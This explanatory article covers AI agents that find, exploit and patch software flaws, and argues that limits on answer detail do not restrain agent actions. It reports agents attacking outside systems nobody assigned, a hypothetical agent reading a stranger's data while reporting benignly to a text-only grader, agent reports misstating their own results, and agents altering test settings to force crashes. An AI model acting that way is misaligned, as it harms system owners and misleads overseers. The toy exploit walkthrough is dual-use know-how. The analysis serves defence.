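# AI agents that find and exploit software flaws, and what they mean for limits on detailed answers

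## What is the difference between explaining an attack and carrying one out?

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider read private data or take over a machine. Security researchers try to find and repair such mistakes before attackers find and use them. At first, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, helped by explaining how a kind of attack works, and a person had to act on the explanation. Since 2024, developers have increasingly connected these models to tools that let them read a program's code, run the program and test their own guesses. With those tools, a model can find a previously unnoticed mistake in real software and produce either a repair or a working attack.

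### Flaws, exploits and patches

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owner did not allow. Official definitions are often broader. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen versions, and many also include weak procedures and controls around the software.

An *exploit* is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to produce an unauthorised effect, and not every vulnerability leads to one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw that a model from the AI company Anthropic found in FFmpeg, a library that most large video services rely on. A specially built video could crash the program, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn that crash into a working exploit. The video is still a *proof of vulnerability*,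 which *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI systems have achieved in this field, defines as an input or procedure that shows that the flaw is real. A working exploit is a stronger proof of vulnerability.

A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A vulnerability that the maker does not know about, and so cannot have patched, is a *zero-day*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name refers to the zero days the maker has to fix the flaw before someone can exploit it. Once the flaw is public, often together with a patch, it becomes an *N-day*. It stays dangerous on every machine without the patch. In companies, a patch for software on staff computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines, according to a study that Lbath and colleagues cite. Carlini and colleagues consider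 N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because attackers can see from the patch where to look.

### Two requests about the same flaw

A language model on its own takes in a prompt and returns a reply, while an *agent* works in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 papers by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), describes this loop as observing the current state of the task, selecting an action, executing it, and reasoning over the result to decide on the next step. The agent acts through *tool calls*, which are instructions to another program, for example to run a command or send a request over a network, rather than text written for a person. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that supplies tools and memory, and divides the work when several copies of the model are used together. A scaffold can be simple. Carlini and colleagues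 put the program under test and its source code on an isolated machine, gave the model a one-paragraph instruction to look for a vulnerability, and let it experiment.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how an attacker could exploit a very common flaw, in which a program copies incoming data into a stretch of memory without checking that it will fit. The chatbot writes two pages explaining that the data can spill into neighbouring memory and change what the program does next. To carry out an attack, the reader must still find the flaw in an actual program, work out how that program lays out its memory, write code, and find out why it fails. Most readers don't have enough skill or patience to do this.

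Now someone gives the same model a copy of the program, a command line and a debugger (a tool for inspecting a program while it runs), and asks for a working exploit. If the agent succeeds, it returns a file that the person can run without knowing how it works.

People have already made the second kind of request. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had restricted to selected partners, to look overnight for flaws that would let an outsider run programs on someone else's machine. The engineers woke up to a complete, working exploit. This is an anecdote from the model's developer, and it doesn't show how often such requests succeed. Carlini and colleagues also spent several days checking and writing up exploits the model had built against the core of the Linux operating system, which is outside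 their specialty. They were very confident that the exploits were correct, because running one gave them full control of the machine, but less confident that they had understood them.

A written explanation of an attack has no effect until someone understands it. In this case, the attack took effect first, and security professionals were still trying to understand it days later.

### A scale from advice to action

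Systems vary in how much of the work they take over. Lbath and colleagues, of NIST and two universities, published a scale for this in November 2026. They based its structure on the levels engineers use for automated driving and defined each level by the part of the task that remains with the human.

| Level | What the system does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task | Everything |
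| A1 | Advises | Every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps | Deciding on the steps |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task | Preparing each target, or helping when the agent gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without human intervention | Choosing the target |
| A5 | Works across many targets over long periods, chooses its own work and recovers from its own failures | No part of the task |

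An AI that explains an attack, however good its advice, still leaves a person to act on it, while an agent that carries out the attack only needs the person to name a target.

The user needs less expertise at each of the two levels in between. In early 2024 most systems were at A2. A model might write a small test program or draft a fix for a scanner alert, as one step in a process that people had designed. This saves labour, but it is little help to someone who doesn't know which steps to ask for. At A3 the agent does the planning, and the person needs only enough skill to set up the target or get a stalled agent moving again. The first A3 agents also appeared in 2024. By October 2025, according to evidence gathered by Lbath and colleagues, agents had reached A4 at finding, proving and patching vulnerabilities. They date A5 to July 2026, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI turned to outside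 systems that nobody had told them to attack.

Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower an agent's level, because that check is how correctness is measured. But an agent reaches a level only if most of the results it delivers are correct. An agent that sends a software maintainer mostly false alarms has not reached A4, even if it produced them without help.

The ratings involve judgement. AI agents did most of the sorting and scoring, drawing on more than 50,000 sources, and two authors reviewed the results. When those two first scored 16 recent cases themselves, they agreed with the automated level in only 10. They spelled out their rules, had everything rescored, and agreed in 15 of 16. A claim that a system is at A3 rather than A4 is therefore worth checking, but the gap between A1 and A4 is much too large for disagreements of this size to obscure.

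*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), one of the older scales, instead ranks agents by the role that the designer leaves to the user. It treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from capability. On that view, a developer can build either an adviser or an unattended worker from the same capable model. The two approaches are compatible, because Lbath and colleagues record the most that anyone has shown a system to do, and a designer can always choose less. A model's behaviour in a chat window is therefore weak evidence of what the same model will do inside a scaffold.

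Opinions about the top of the scale have quickly become outdated. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper from that June, defined its own six levels and listed the highest, full autonomy, as "aspirational". That level requires AI to handle every security task in all conditions, which is more than A5 requires, and no system has met it. But agents were choosing their own targets thirteen months later.

Lbath and colleagues' scale stops at the proof that a vulnerability is real, even if that proof is a working exploit, and leaves out what an intruder does afterwards inside somebody's network. The distinction between advice and action still applies to that later stage. Anthropic's investigators drew it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), where they wrote that the attackers had used AI "not just as an advisor" but to execute the attacks.

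### Why computer security is the clearest case

A model that can only issue commands to other programs cannot mix chemicals or pick a physical lock. In most fields where instructions can be dangerous, someone still has to follow them in a laboratory or workshop, where much can go wrong that the instructions don't cover. Software security work doesn't require this physical step, because the target, the tools and the exploit are all programs. An agent with a command line therefore has roughly the same tools as a human researcher.

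Security work also suits an agent that calls tools in a loop much better than a chatbot that gives a single reply. Nie and colleagues point out that security analysts rarely settle a problem with one answer. They inspect evidence, form a hypothesis, try a tool, read the output and revise the plan.

An exploit is easier to check than an explanation, because a wrong exploit fails when someone runs it, while a wrong explanation can read as well as a right one. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, gave this as their main reason for testing models on actual crashes: "either a crash occurs, or it doesn't". They warned that graders who assess written answers can mistakenly accept plausible but vague explanations.

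A June 2024 experiment by Glazunov and Brand shows that anyone who judged GPT-4 Turbo by its one-shot written answers would have badly underrated it as an agent. Meta had published a set of small programs with planted flaws and asked models to reply with an input that would trigger the flaw, with no tools and no room to reason. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored 0.05 out of 1 on the memory-overflow tests. Glazunov and Brand gave it a code browser, a debugger, a place to run scripts and an automatic check of its results. It then scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 when allowed ten. Repetition alone does not explain the gain, because twenty attempts at Meta's original version raised the score only to 0.20. The gain cannot be credited to the tools alone either, because the new set-up also let the model reason at length. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo barely benefited from the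 new set-up, with its score over twenty attempts rising from 0.19 to 0.21. The programs were tiny compared with real software, and the two researchers thought at the time that such systems needed substantial progress before they could matter in daily security work.

Checking by running works best for memory errors, where a standard tool can detect the moment a program touches memory it should not. Anthropic's staff sent 112 such reports from an earlier Claude model about the Firefox browser, and every one was a real bug. Flaws in a program's logic are harder to check this way. If a login page lets in a stranger because its designer overlooked a case, the program does not crash, and Carlini and colleagues concede that they lose their near-perfect check for such flaws. An attacker's exploit is also often easier to verify than a defender's patch, because a patch can block the known exploit and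 pass every test while the underlying cause remains. Lbath and colleagues therefore count those checks as necessary but not sufficient.

### Safeguards made for explanations

Finding and proving software flaws are *dual-use* skills, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems so that they can fix the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. Of the four tasks that Lbath and colleagues rate, only patching is primarily defensive; finding flaws, proving them and checking patches can help either side. A developer that barred its models from the subject would take a tool away from defenders as well as attackers.

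Chatbot developers compromised by limiting detail, so a model can discuss a risky subject in general terms but not give usable instructions. OpenAI takes a similar approach with safe completions, a method of training a model to give the most helpful answer that stays within a safety policy. Limiting detail makes sense at A1, where the person must perform every action and a missing detail is a real obstacle. At A4, the person asks for a result, and the details may never appear in the reply.

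Turning a chatbot into an agent appears to weaken other protections as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), drawing on studies going back to 2024, reports that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models are as chatbots. Nie and colleagues raise a similar concern about engineering, writing that researchers have built security agents that can act, but not yet agents "whose authority is bounded". The questions for developers are whether safeguards built for explanations still work when the model no longer has to explain anything, and what could replace them without shutting out the people who repair software.

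## How does an AI agent find a flaw and prove it?

An agent looking for a flaw takes an action, reads the result, and repeats until it has a proof or has nothing left to try. A toy program is small enough to show every step.

### A program that trusts a stated length

A small server receives messages and sends their text back. The first byte of a message gives its type, the second gives the length of the text, and the text follows. The server stores each message in a block of memory exactly as long as the message and passes it to this function, in the programming language C:

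```c
int reply(const unsigned char *msg, size_t size) {
    unsigned char out[255];
    if (size < 2 || msg[0] != 1) return ERROR;  // type must be 1
    size_t length = msg[1];                     // length the sender states
    memcpy(out, msg + 2, length);               // copy that many bytes
    return send_back(out, length);
}
```

A sender who writes "hello" and states a length of 5 gets "hello" back. The function never compares the stated length with the real one, so if the sender states 200, it copies the five letters and the next 195 bytes in memory, which could be another user's data.

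Suppose someone puts the server and its source code on an isolated machine and asks an agent to find a vulnerability. The run might go like this:

| Step | Agent's reasoning (text) | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | This function handles data from outside, so start here | Open the source file | The code above |
| Form a hypothesis | The sender controls the length; an earlier check might still catch a false one | Search the code for other uses of the length | No check found |
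| Build | An ordinary build may hide a bad read | Compile the server with AddressSanitizer | Server ready to run |
| Try an input | State a length of 200 but send five letters | Send 200, "hello" | Error message, no crash |
| Revise | The first byte must be the type, so the length was in the wrong place | Send 1, 200, "hello" | Crash: read past the end of a 7-byte block |
| Confirm | An honest length should cause no crash | Send 1, 5, "hello" | The server replies "hello" |

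AddressSanitizer, a standard tool for catching memory errors, builds extra checks into the program. Without those checks, the server would probably send back the stray bytes and keep running, and an agent that watched only for crashes would miss the flaw. The seven-byte message that caused the crash is the proof of vulnerability. The agent stops there, because working out what an outsider could gain from the neighbouring memory is a separate task.

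An agent's first input typically fails. Glazunov and Brand published a full log in which GPT-4 Turbo found code that copied data without checking its size and built an oversized input, but overlooked a number that the program reads first. The program quit with the error "couldn't read string". The model used that message to identify that its bytes were misaligned, and added the four missing bytes. The next run triggered AddressSanitizer.

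In large programs, the first idea can be much vaguer. Google Project Zero (2024) described how its agent Big Sleep, running on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a flaw in the database engine SQLite. The team gave the agent a recent change to the code and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. The agent suspected "incorrect constraint handling" but couldn't say what was incorrect. Its first test needed an add-on missing from that copy of SQLite, so it searched the code for a built-in feature that would reach the same function. The new test crashed the program, but the cause was a slightly different bug from the one the agent had tried to trigger. After the crash, the agent was able to explain the flaw precisely. A field that normally holds a column number can also hold -1, and one function did not allow for that. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached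 an official release. If the team had required a convincing explanation before any test, it might have missed the flaw.

Someone also has to decide where the agent looks. Carlini and colleagues first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet gets a 5. They then started a separate agent on each file, starting with the highest-rated, so that hundreds of agents would not all report the same bug. Glazunov and Brand found that a single run explores several ideas very inefficiently, so they started several independent runs, each with at most 16 steps and a way to give up early. The code may still have flaws when an agent gives up.

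### What the model adds to older tools

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer would find the toy flaw almost at once, because about one random message in 256 has the right type byte, and nearly all short messages of that type state a length that is too large. *Static analysis* examines code without running it. A static analyser could trace the length from the message to the copy and warn that nothing checks it on the way. Such warnings are often false, for example when another part of the program makes the copy safe, and a person has to sort through them. A fuzzer produces an input that causes a crash, and Glazunov and Brand consider this precision a significant reason why fuzzing is much more widely used than static analysis.

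A language model can read code, as a static analyser does, and also write an input to test for a suspected flaw, rather than relying on chance to produce one. This helps most when a crash depends on an unlikely combination of conditions. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw is triggered only when a single video frame is divided into 65,536 slices, while real video uses a handful. Fuzzers had missed it for years. The model found that the program counted slices with no upper limit but stored the count in a table with room for only 65,536 different values.

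Google Project Zero also ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time, and it did not find the SQLite flaw. The comparison is somewhat unfair to fuzzing. The team conceded that its fuzzer was poorly suited to database queries, since a program rejects most random text before doing anything with it. The usual fuzzing set-ups for SQLite had also left out the affected code or used an older version of it. In 2024 the team still thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably find at least as many flaws as its agent.

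The methods also work together. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes an agent system that Firefox's developers built on their existing fuzzing infrastructure. The model reads a file and writes a test, and the infrastructure builds and runs the browser. The developers found the system particularly useful for finding flaws that let an attacker escape the *sandbox*, the restricted process in which Firefox displays a web page. These flaws are notoriously hard to find by fuzzing.

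### Why running the program filters out false claims

Before building this system, Mozilla asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code and list its vulnerabilities. So many of the answers were wrong that the method was impractical at scale. The developers credit the improvement since then to better models and to agents that create and run their own tests.

The toy server shows why a test helps. Suppose a function in another file discards every message whose stated length is false. A model that had read only `reply` could still describe the flaw, but the description would be wrong. When the agent sends its test message to the whole server, the message never reaches the copy and nothing crashes.

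If AddressSanitizer reports nothing, Mozilla's system prompts the agent to keep working. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, counted fewer than 15 false positives in total. Most arose because the agent had changed a condition to cause the crash, for instance by turning on a setting meant only for testing. In the toy case, an agent could call `reply` directly, skipping the function that discards false lengths, and get a real crash that no outsider could cause.

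An agent can also pass a crash test with a crash that nobody was looking for. Glazunov and Brand found that some of the benchmark programs they used stopped on certain ordinary characters because of a stray check unrelated to the planted flaw. After they removed the check, GPT-4 Turbo's score over twenty attempts on those tests fell from 0.76 to 0.55. On real software, Anthropic acknowledged that not all the Firefox test cases it submitted mattered for security, although its staff had tried to validate the bugs first. Running a program cannot settle whether a bug matters, so Carlini and colleagues end each search by giving the report to another copy of the model and asking it to judge whether the bug is "real and interesting".

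### Co-RedTeam with and without execution

In *Co-RedTeam* (February 2026), He, Fox and colleagues at Google and Michigan State University measured how much worse an agent system performs when it cannot run anything. Their system divides the loop among several agents that all use the same underlying model.

In the discovery stage, an analysis agent browses the code and consults a small library of common weaknesses. For each suspected flaw, it must name the point where untrusted data enters, the point where the program uses it dangerously, and the reason existing protection fails. For the toy server, these would be the second byte of the message, the copy, and the missing comparison. A critique agent then approves the finding, rejects it, or sends it back for better evidence, for up to three rounds.

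In the exploitation stage, the system tries to reproduce the flaw. A planner keeps a list of steps, marks each as planned, done or blocked, and proposes the next command. A validation agent checks that the command is well formed and fits its purpose, and an execution agent runs it in an isolated container. An evaluation agent compares the outcome with what the planner expected and suggests what to try next. The cycle ends when the system reproduces the flaw, judges further progress unlikely, or reaches 20 rounds. The system stores lessons from each task in a memory that it can search during later tasks.

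He and colleagues used three benchmarks. CyBench consists of security puzzles, each with a hidden string to recover. BountyBench uses flaws in real software, and the agent either gets a description of the flaw ("exploit") or must find it unaided ("detect"). In CyberGym, the agent must produce an input that reproduces a described flaw. One CyberGym task closely resembles the toy example, with an image reader that fails to check that a block of data is at least five bytes long.

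| Set-up (share of tasks solved) | CyBench | BountyBench exploit | BountyBench detect | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, Gemini 3 Pro | 63.7% | 65.0% | 20.0% | 37.3% |
| Full system, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 31.5% |
| Same system without execution | 17.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 13.6% | 12.5% | 0% | 8.3% |

Without the ability to run programs, the system gains very little from its division of labour. On the BountyBench exploit tasks, it does no better than the model alone. Removing any other single part, such as the memory or the validation agent, lowers performance much less. However, the experiment does not show how much of the drop comes from losing the ability to filter out false claims, because an agent also runs programs to learn how they behave, and some puzzles are hard to solve without running anything.

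Executing code also cannot give an agent good guesses about possible flaws. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 14.3% of the flaws that Co-RedTeam reported in the detection tasks counted as correct. He et al. tested models from 2025, and newer agents do much better. According to Lbath et al., the best agents' reports held up as often as an expert's by November 2026.

### Fixing the flaw and checking the fix

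One line repairs the toy server, placed just before the copy:

```c
if (length > size - 2) return ERROR;
```

The `- 2` accounts for the type and length bytes, so the server now rejects any message whose stated text length exceeds the text it contains. To check the patch, the agent rebuilds the server and resends the seven-byte proof, which should now produce an error message instead of a crash. The agent then runs the server's ordinary tests to check that valid messages still get a reply.

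*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a system that uses the same sequence of checks. It was entered in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA. If a patch fails to compile or the proof still works, the system adds the error output to the model's conversation and asks for another attempt. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for repairs, counts a proof as valid only if it triggers the flaw before the patch and fails to do so afterwards, because a broken proof that never triggered the flaw could make any patch look successful.

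A wrong patch can still pass the checks. Suppose the agent makes the toy server refuse every stated length above 100. The proof no longer works because it states 200, and tests with short greetings pass. But a message that states 50 and carries five letters still makes the server read past the end. *PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch that passes all the checks "plausible", and gives removing an important function as another example of a plausible but wrong patch. In the toy case, someone, or another agent, would have to think of two more tests with "hello" to expose the bad patch, one checking that the server accepts a stated length of 5 and one checking that it refuses 6.

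Many attempted repairs fail earlier because the model changes the wrong part of the code. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) tested 12 models on real vulnerabilities and in most cases found this mistake in 60% to 78% of attempts. The proof exposes some of these errors. For example, if the agent put its check inside `send_back`, the server would no longer send the stray bytes, but the copy would still read them and AddressSanitizer would still stop the program.

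Human patches are imperfect too. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the flaw. They also cite a benchmark in which a language model, asked to judge patches, agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases. That rate is high enough to help sort patches, but too low to replace review where a mistake would do serious harm. Mozilla's staff wrote and reviewed the Firefox patches, and more than 100 people contributed code.

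### What a person reads

In the toy run, a person needs to read only a short report, with the seven-byte message attached, and a one-line patch. The commands go to a compiler and a server. The agent's reasoning is in ordinary English, but it mainly guides the same model's next step.

In Co-RedTeam, each reply from the planner has separate fields for its thoughts and its next action, which is usually a command or script ready to run. The validation agent, rather than a person, approves the command. The evaluation agent also writes in full sentences, which the planner reads.

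A person can watch an agent do all of this, but can't keep up with many agents at once. Mozilla's engineers at first watched their agent live in a terminal and adjusted its instructions. Once it worked well, they ran many copies in parallel on temporary machines. Each copy wrote its findings to a database, and the system then destroyed the machine.

The text meant for people can also be wrong about what the agent did. In one sample run that He and colleagues published, Co-RedTeam had to find a string hidden in a program. Its final report opens with a summary stating that the puzzle "remains unattempted and unsolved", but later lists the three steps that solved it and the hidden string.

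## Why does a limit on detail work for answers but not for actions?

Until 2025, OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully with a risky request or to refuse it, and the choice depended heavily on the wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two requests for the same technical figures about setting off a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's model o3 supplied the figures when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused when it sounded slightly more sinister. OpenAI had trained the model to judge the person asking, even though the danger lay in the figures.

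Safe completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the model's answer instead of the user's request. It limits detail using an explicit score, so we can work out what the same score would reward in an agent.

### Three ways to answer

The training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a risky prompt together with the written safety policy for that subject, and records how it reasons and what it answers. Another model filters out the unsafe answers, and the new model learns from the rest. The examples teach it to choose among three kinds of response:

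- a direct answer, when the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, meaning general guidance without usable instructions, when the policy restricts the content but does not ban it;
- a refusal with a brief reason and an alternative, when the model cannot safely help even in part.

OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing to define where general guidance ends. The old policy depended on whether a prompt sought advice or instructions. The new threshold is *meaningful facilitation*, when a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and new ideas count towards it. For example, a model may describe in broad terms how car thieves usually work, but if the user announces a plan to blow up a building, it should refuse to give even general information.

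### A reward that multiplies

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many prompts and learns to favour the kinds of answer that score well. Two further models do the scoring. One rates helpfulness, *h*, and the other rates safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

An answer can get a high *h* directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a useful alternative or a well-explained refusal. The value of *s* is 0 for a severe or definite breach of the policy, 1 for full compliance, and in between for borderline cases.

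Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a program that makes the toy server from the previous section return other users' data. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete, working exploit | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit code with some parts missing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| A general explanation of the flaw and how to fix it | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
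| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The two scores are multiplied, so extra detail increases the reward only if it raises helpfulness by a larger factor than it lowers safety. Going from the general explanation to the incomplete exploit raises *h* by a third but cuts *s* by more than half, so the general explanation gets the highest reward. With these numbers, the incomplete exploit still gets a higher reward than a bare refusal, so the method depends on the model finding a safe answer that is also useful.

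### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions, and kept everything else the same. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers per prompt. A reasoning model graded every answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

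In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher on helpfulness, because warnings and alternatives replaced flat refusals. The one small loss was on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The newer models' unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful.

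Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 of the prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's answer more helpful in 30%. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, but the results from the controlled pair and the outside reviewers agree, and there is little reason to doubt that the method works for a chatbot's written answers.

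### The same reward for an agent

Both reward models score the prompt and the assistant's final response. A chatbot's final response is everything the user receives, but an agent's may be one sentence after several hundred tool calls.

Suppose a user gives an agent the address of someone else's server and asks whether the server has the same flaw as the toy program. The agent sends a message with a false length, receives a stranger's data and saves it to a file. It then tells the user that the server is vulnerable and that its owner should install the latest version.

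That message is accurate and sensible. A grader that read only the message might give it 0.9 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety (again, illustrative numbers), for a reward of 0.9, which is higher than any reply in the table. A grader that also read the tool calls could set *s* to 0, and the reward would drop to 0. Training with the first grader would encourage the model to do the same again.

The example is hypothetical, since Yuan and colleagues tested the reward on ChatGPT prompts. A careful grader might also suspect the prompt because it mentions a server without saying who owns it, but many legitimate requests do the same.

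### How OpenAI extended the training

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show a gradual move from grading text to grading actions. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) sets out three classes of cybersecurity request for a model built to work as a coding agent. The model complies with low-risk dual-use requests, which include legitimate or educational work. It gives a safe completion for high-risk dual-use requests, which include complex exploitation, large-scale scanning and vulnerability research by agents. Harmful actions, such as stealing credentials or data from other people's systems, are prohibited.

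These definitions cover what an agent does as well as what it writes, and OpenAI tested the model on both chat and agent tasks. It acknowledged that its chat tests of disallowed content did not reflect the real-world risk of a coding model. Still, it described a safe completion in terms of withholding high-risk *information*. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported that the company had built on the same approach for a general-purpose model.

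The change is clearer in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with what was then the company's most capable public model. The card includes a set of tests called "Agentic Safe Completions", which check the model's actions as well as its final response. For cybersecurity, OpenAI has added training environments based on records of real use to teach the model "not only to respond safely but also to act safely". The matching evaluations score each run from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe and allowed). In the toy example, a grader of this kind would have access to the false length and the stranger's data.

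OpenAI reports that Astra avoids harmful actions better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test cases are deliberately hard, so the scores do not show how often either model misbehaves in ordinary use. More importantly, OpenAI, which developed safe completions, no longer relies on an agent's final message to judge whether the agent behaved safely. A grader can check an explanation by comparing the text with a policy, but to judge an action it often also needs to know whether the user had permission to access the server involved.

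### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on a limit on detail has four premises:

1. A limit on detail protects people by leaving work for whoever reads the answer.
2. An explanation can be more or less detailed, but an agent cannot run a working exploit "in general terms".
3. The agent does the work that a vague answer would have left to the user, so the user's skill no longer limits the result.
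4. The decisive content may never reach a human reader.

If all four are true, a safeguard can strip every dangerous detail from the reply and leave the attack intact.

A limit on detail works for answers because it leaves work for the reader. This follows from how OpenAI defines the threshold, since an answer can lower a barrier only if somebody still has to get past it. The protection was always uneven, because a beginner who reads a general account of memory errors still needs months of study, while an experienced exploit writer learns nothing new from it. A limit on detail therefore mainly stops people who lack skill, who also gain most from an agent.

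An agent cannot exploit a flaw in general terms, though it can succeed to different degrees. ExploitBench, one of the tests that OpenAI ran on Astra, recognises 16 separate achievements, from reaching the flawed code to running any program the attacker likes. An agent can stop at any of these points, but each one is something that has actually happened to a program. An exploit that reads a little memory is weaker than one that takes over the machine, but it is just as specific. A developer can therefore limit how far an agent goes, even though it cannot make the agent's actions less specific.

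**The user's skill no longer matters.** OpenAI tested this by having Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. The company's experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not contribute ideas or steer the research. Astra produced a working exploit for the operating system within 12 hours and one for the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release.

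Someone still had to supply the source code, tools and computing power, and the experiment allowed up to 64 copies of the agent to work under the main one. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets in its own tests of Astra. The premise was also less true of slightly earlier models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the strongest models of that generation could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not attack hardened targets from start to finish on their own. A user of such a model needs enough skill to join the pieces. How much the user's skill matters depends on the model and the target, and it matters less with each generation.

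The content an agent produces as it works may reach the model's developer even though it never reaches the user. When an agent runs on the developer's service, the developer can record the model's tool calls. The developer may then know more about how the model is used than it did with chatbots, whose users took an explanation away and did the rest out of sight. If the user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer sees none of this activity.

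The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that limiting the detail in an agent's answers does not restrain its actions. A safeguard that examines those actions might still restrain them.

A limit on detail can apply to a program printed in a chat, because the program is part of the answer and reward models can give it a lower score. One objection is that code was always close to action. Chatbots have written programs for years, and pasting one into a command line takes no more skill than starting an agent. Those programs used to fail most of the time, as GPT-4 Turbo's one-shot replies did in Glazunov and Brand's 2024 experiment, but the objection has become stronger because better models need fewer corrections. Even if a chatbot can write a working exploit at the first attempt, the limit can still apply to its answer, but it stops working when the exploit goes straight from the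 model to another program.

### Limits by stage of work

If an agent's actions cannot be vague, a developer can instead decide which ones to permit. The developer might let the agent find flaws but not exploit them, or write patches but not produce proof that the flaws are real.

OpenAI's figures show that limits of this kind have a large effect. The company's Daybreak programme relaxes some restrictions for vetted defenders, at a level called Daybreak Blue. The table gives the share of tasks OpenAI's models completed with and without that access.

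| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to test its defences) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue access, both models completed every task that involved finding, analysing or patching vulnerabilities, but the limit still applied to more advanced work. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests. The specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only at the programme's higher level, completed 95% of requests involving exploit chains and similar work, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). The same Astra model built exploits in OpenAI's laboratory but hardly ever writes one for an ordinary customer,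 so the difference comes from what OpenAI permits.

Limits on detail hinder people who repair software without special access. OpenAI concedes in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". A volunteer who maintains a small library may lack the proof needed to confirm a reported flaw and test the patch.

The same input can also be both a proof of vulnerability and an exploit. In the toy server, the seven-byte message with a false length proves the vulnerability by crashing the copy built with AddressSanitizer. Sent to an ordinary copy, the same message would probably return another user's data, which makes it an exploit, so no rule can allow the proof and forbid the exploit. Such a rule would have held back a good deal with the old FFmpeg flaw described earlier, because a crash was still far from a useful attack.

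Permitted work can even reveal details that a rule is meant to withhold. A patch shows an attacker where to look for the flaw it fixes, which is why Carlini and colleagues worry about N-days. OpenAI also warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across several sessions, accounts and tools to cause harm. It had already concluded in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that the most serious cyber risks are better assessed by looking at the whole operation or campaign than at single actions.

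But such a user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to fit them together, so a stage limit brings back some of the need for skill that agents had removed. It is likely to stop a beginner and slow a competent attacker, but it also makes honest users apply for access. Telling these groups apart is a separate problem for developers.

### Where someone still has to do the work

The case for keeping limits on detail is strongest in biology, because a person who reads how to grow a dangerous virus must still grow it in a laboratory.

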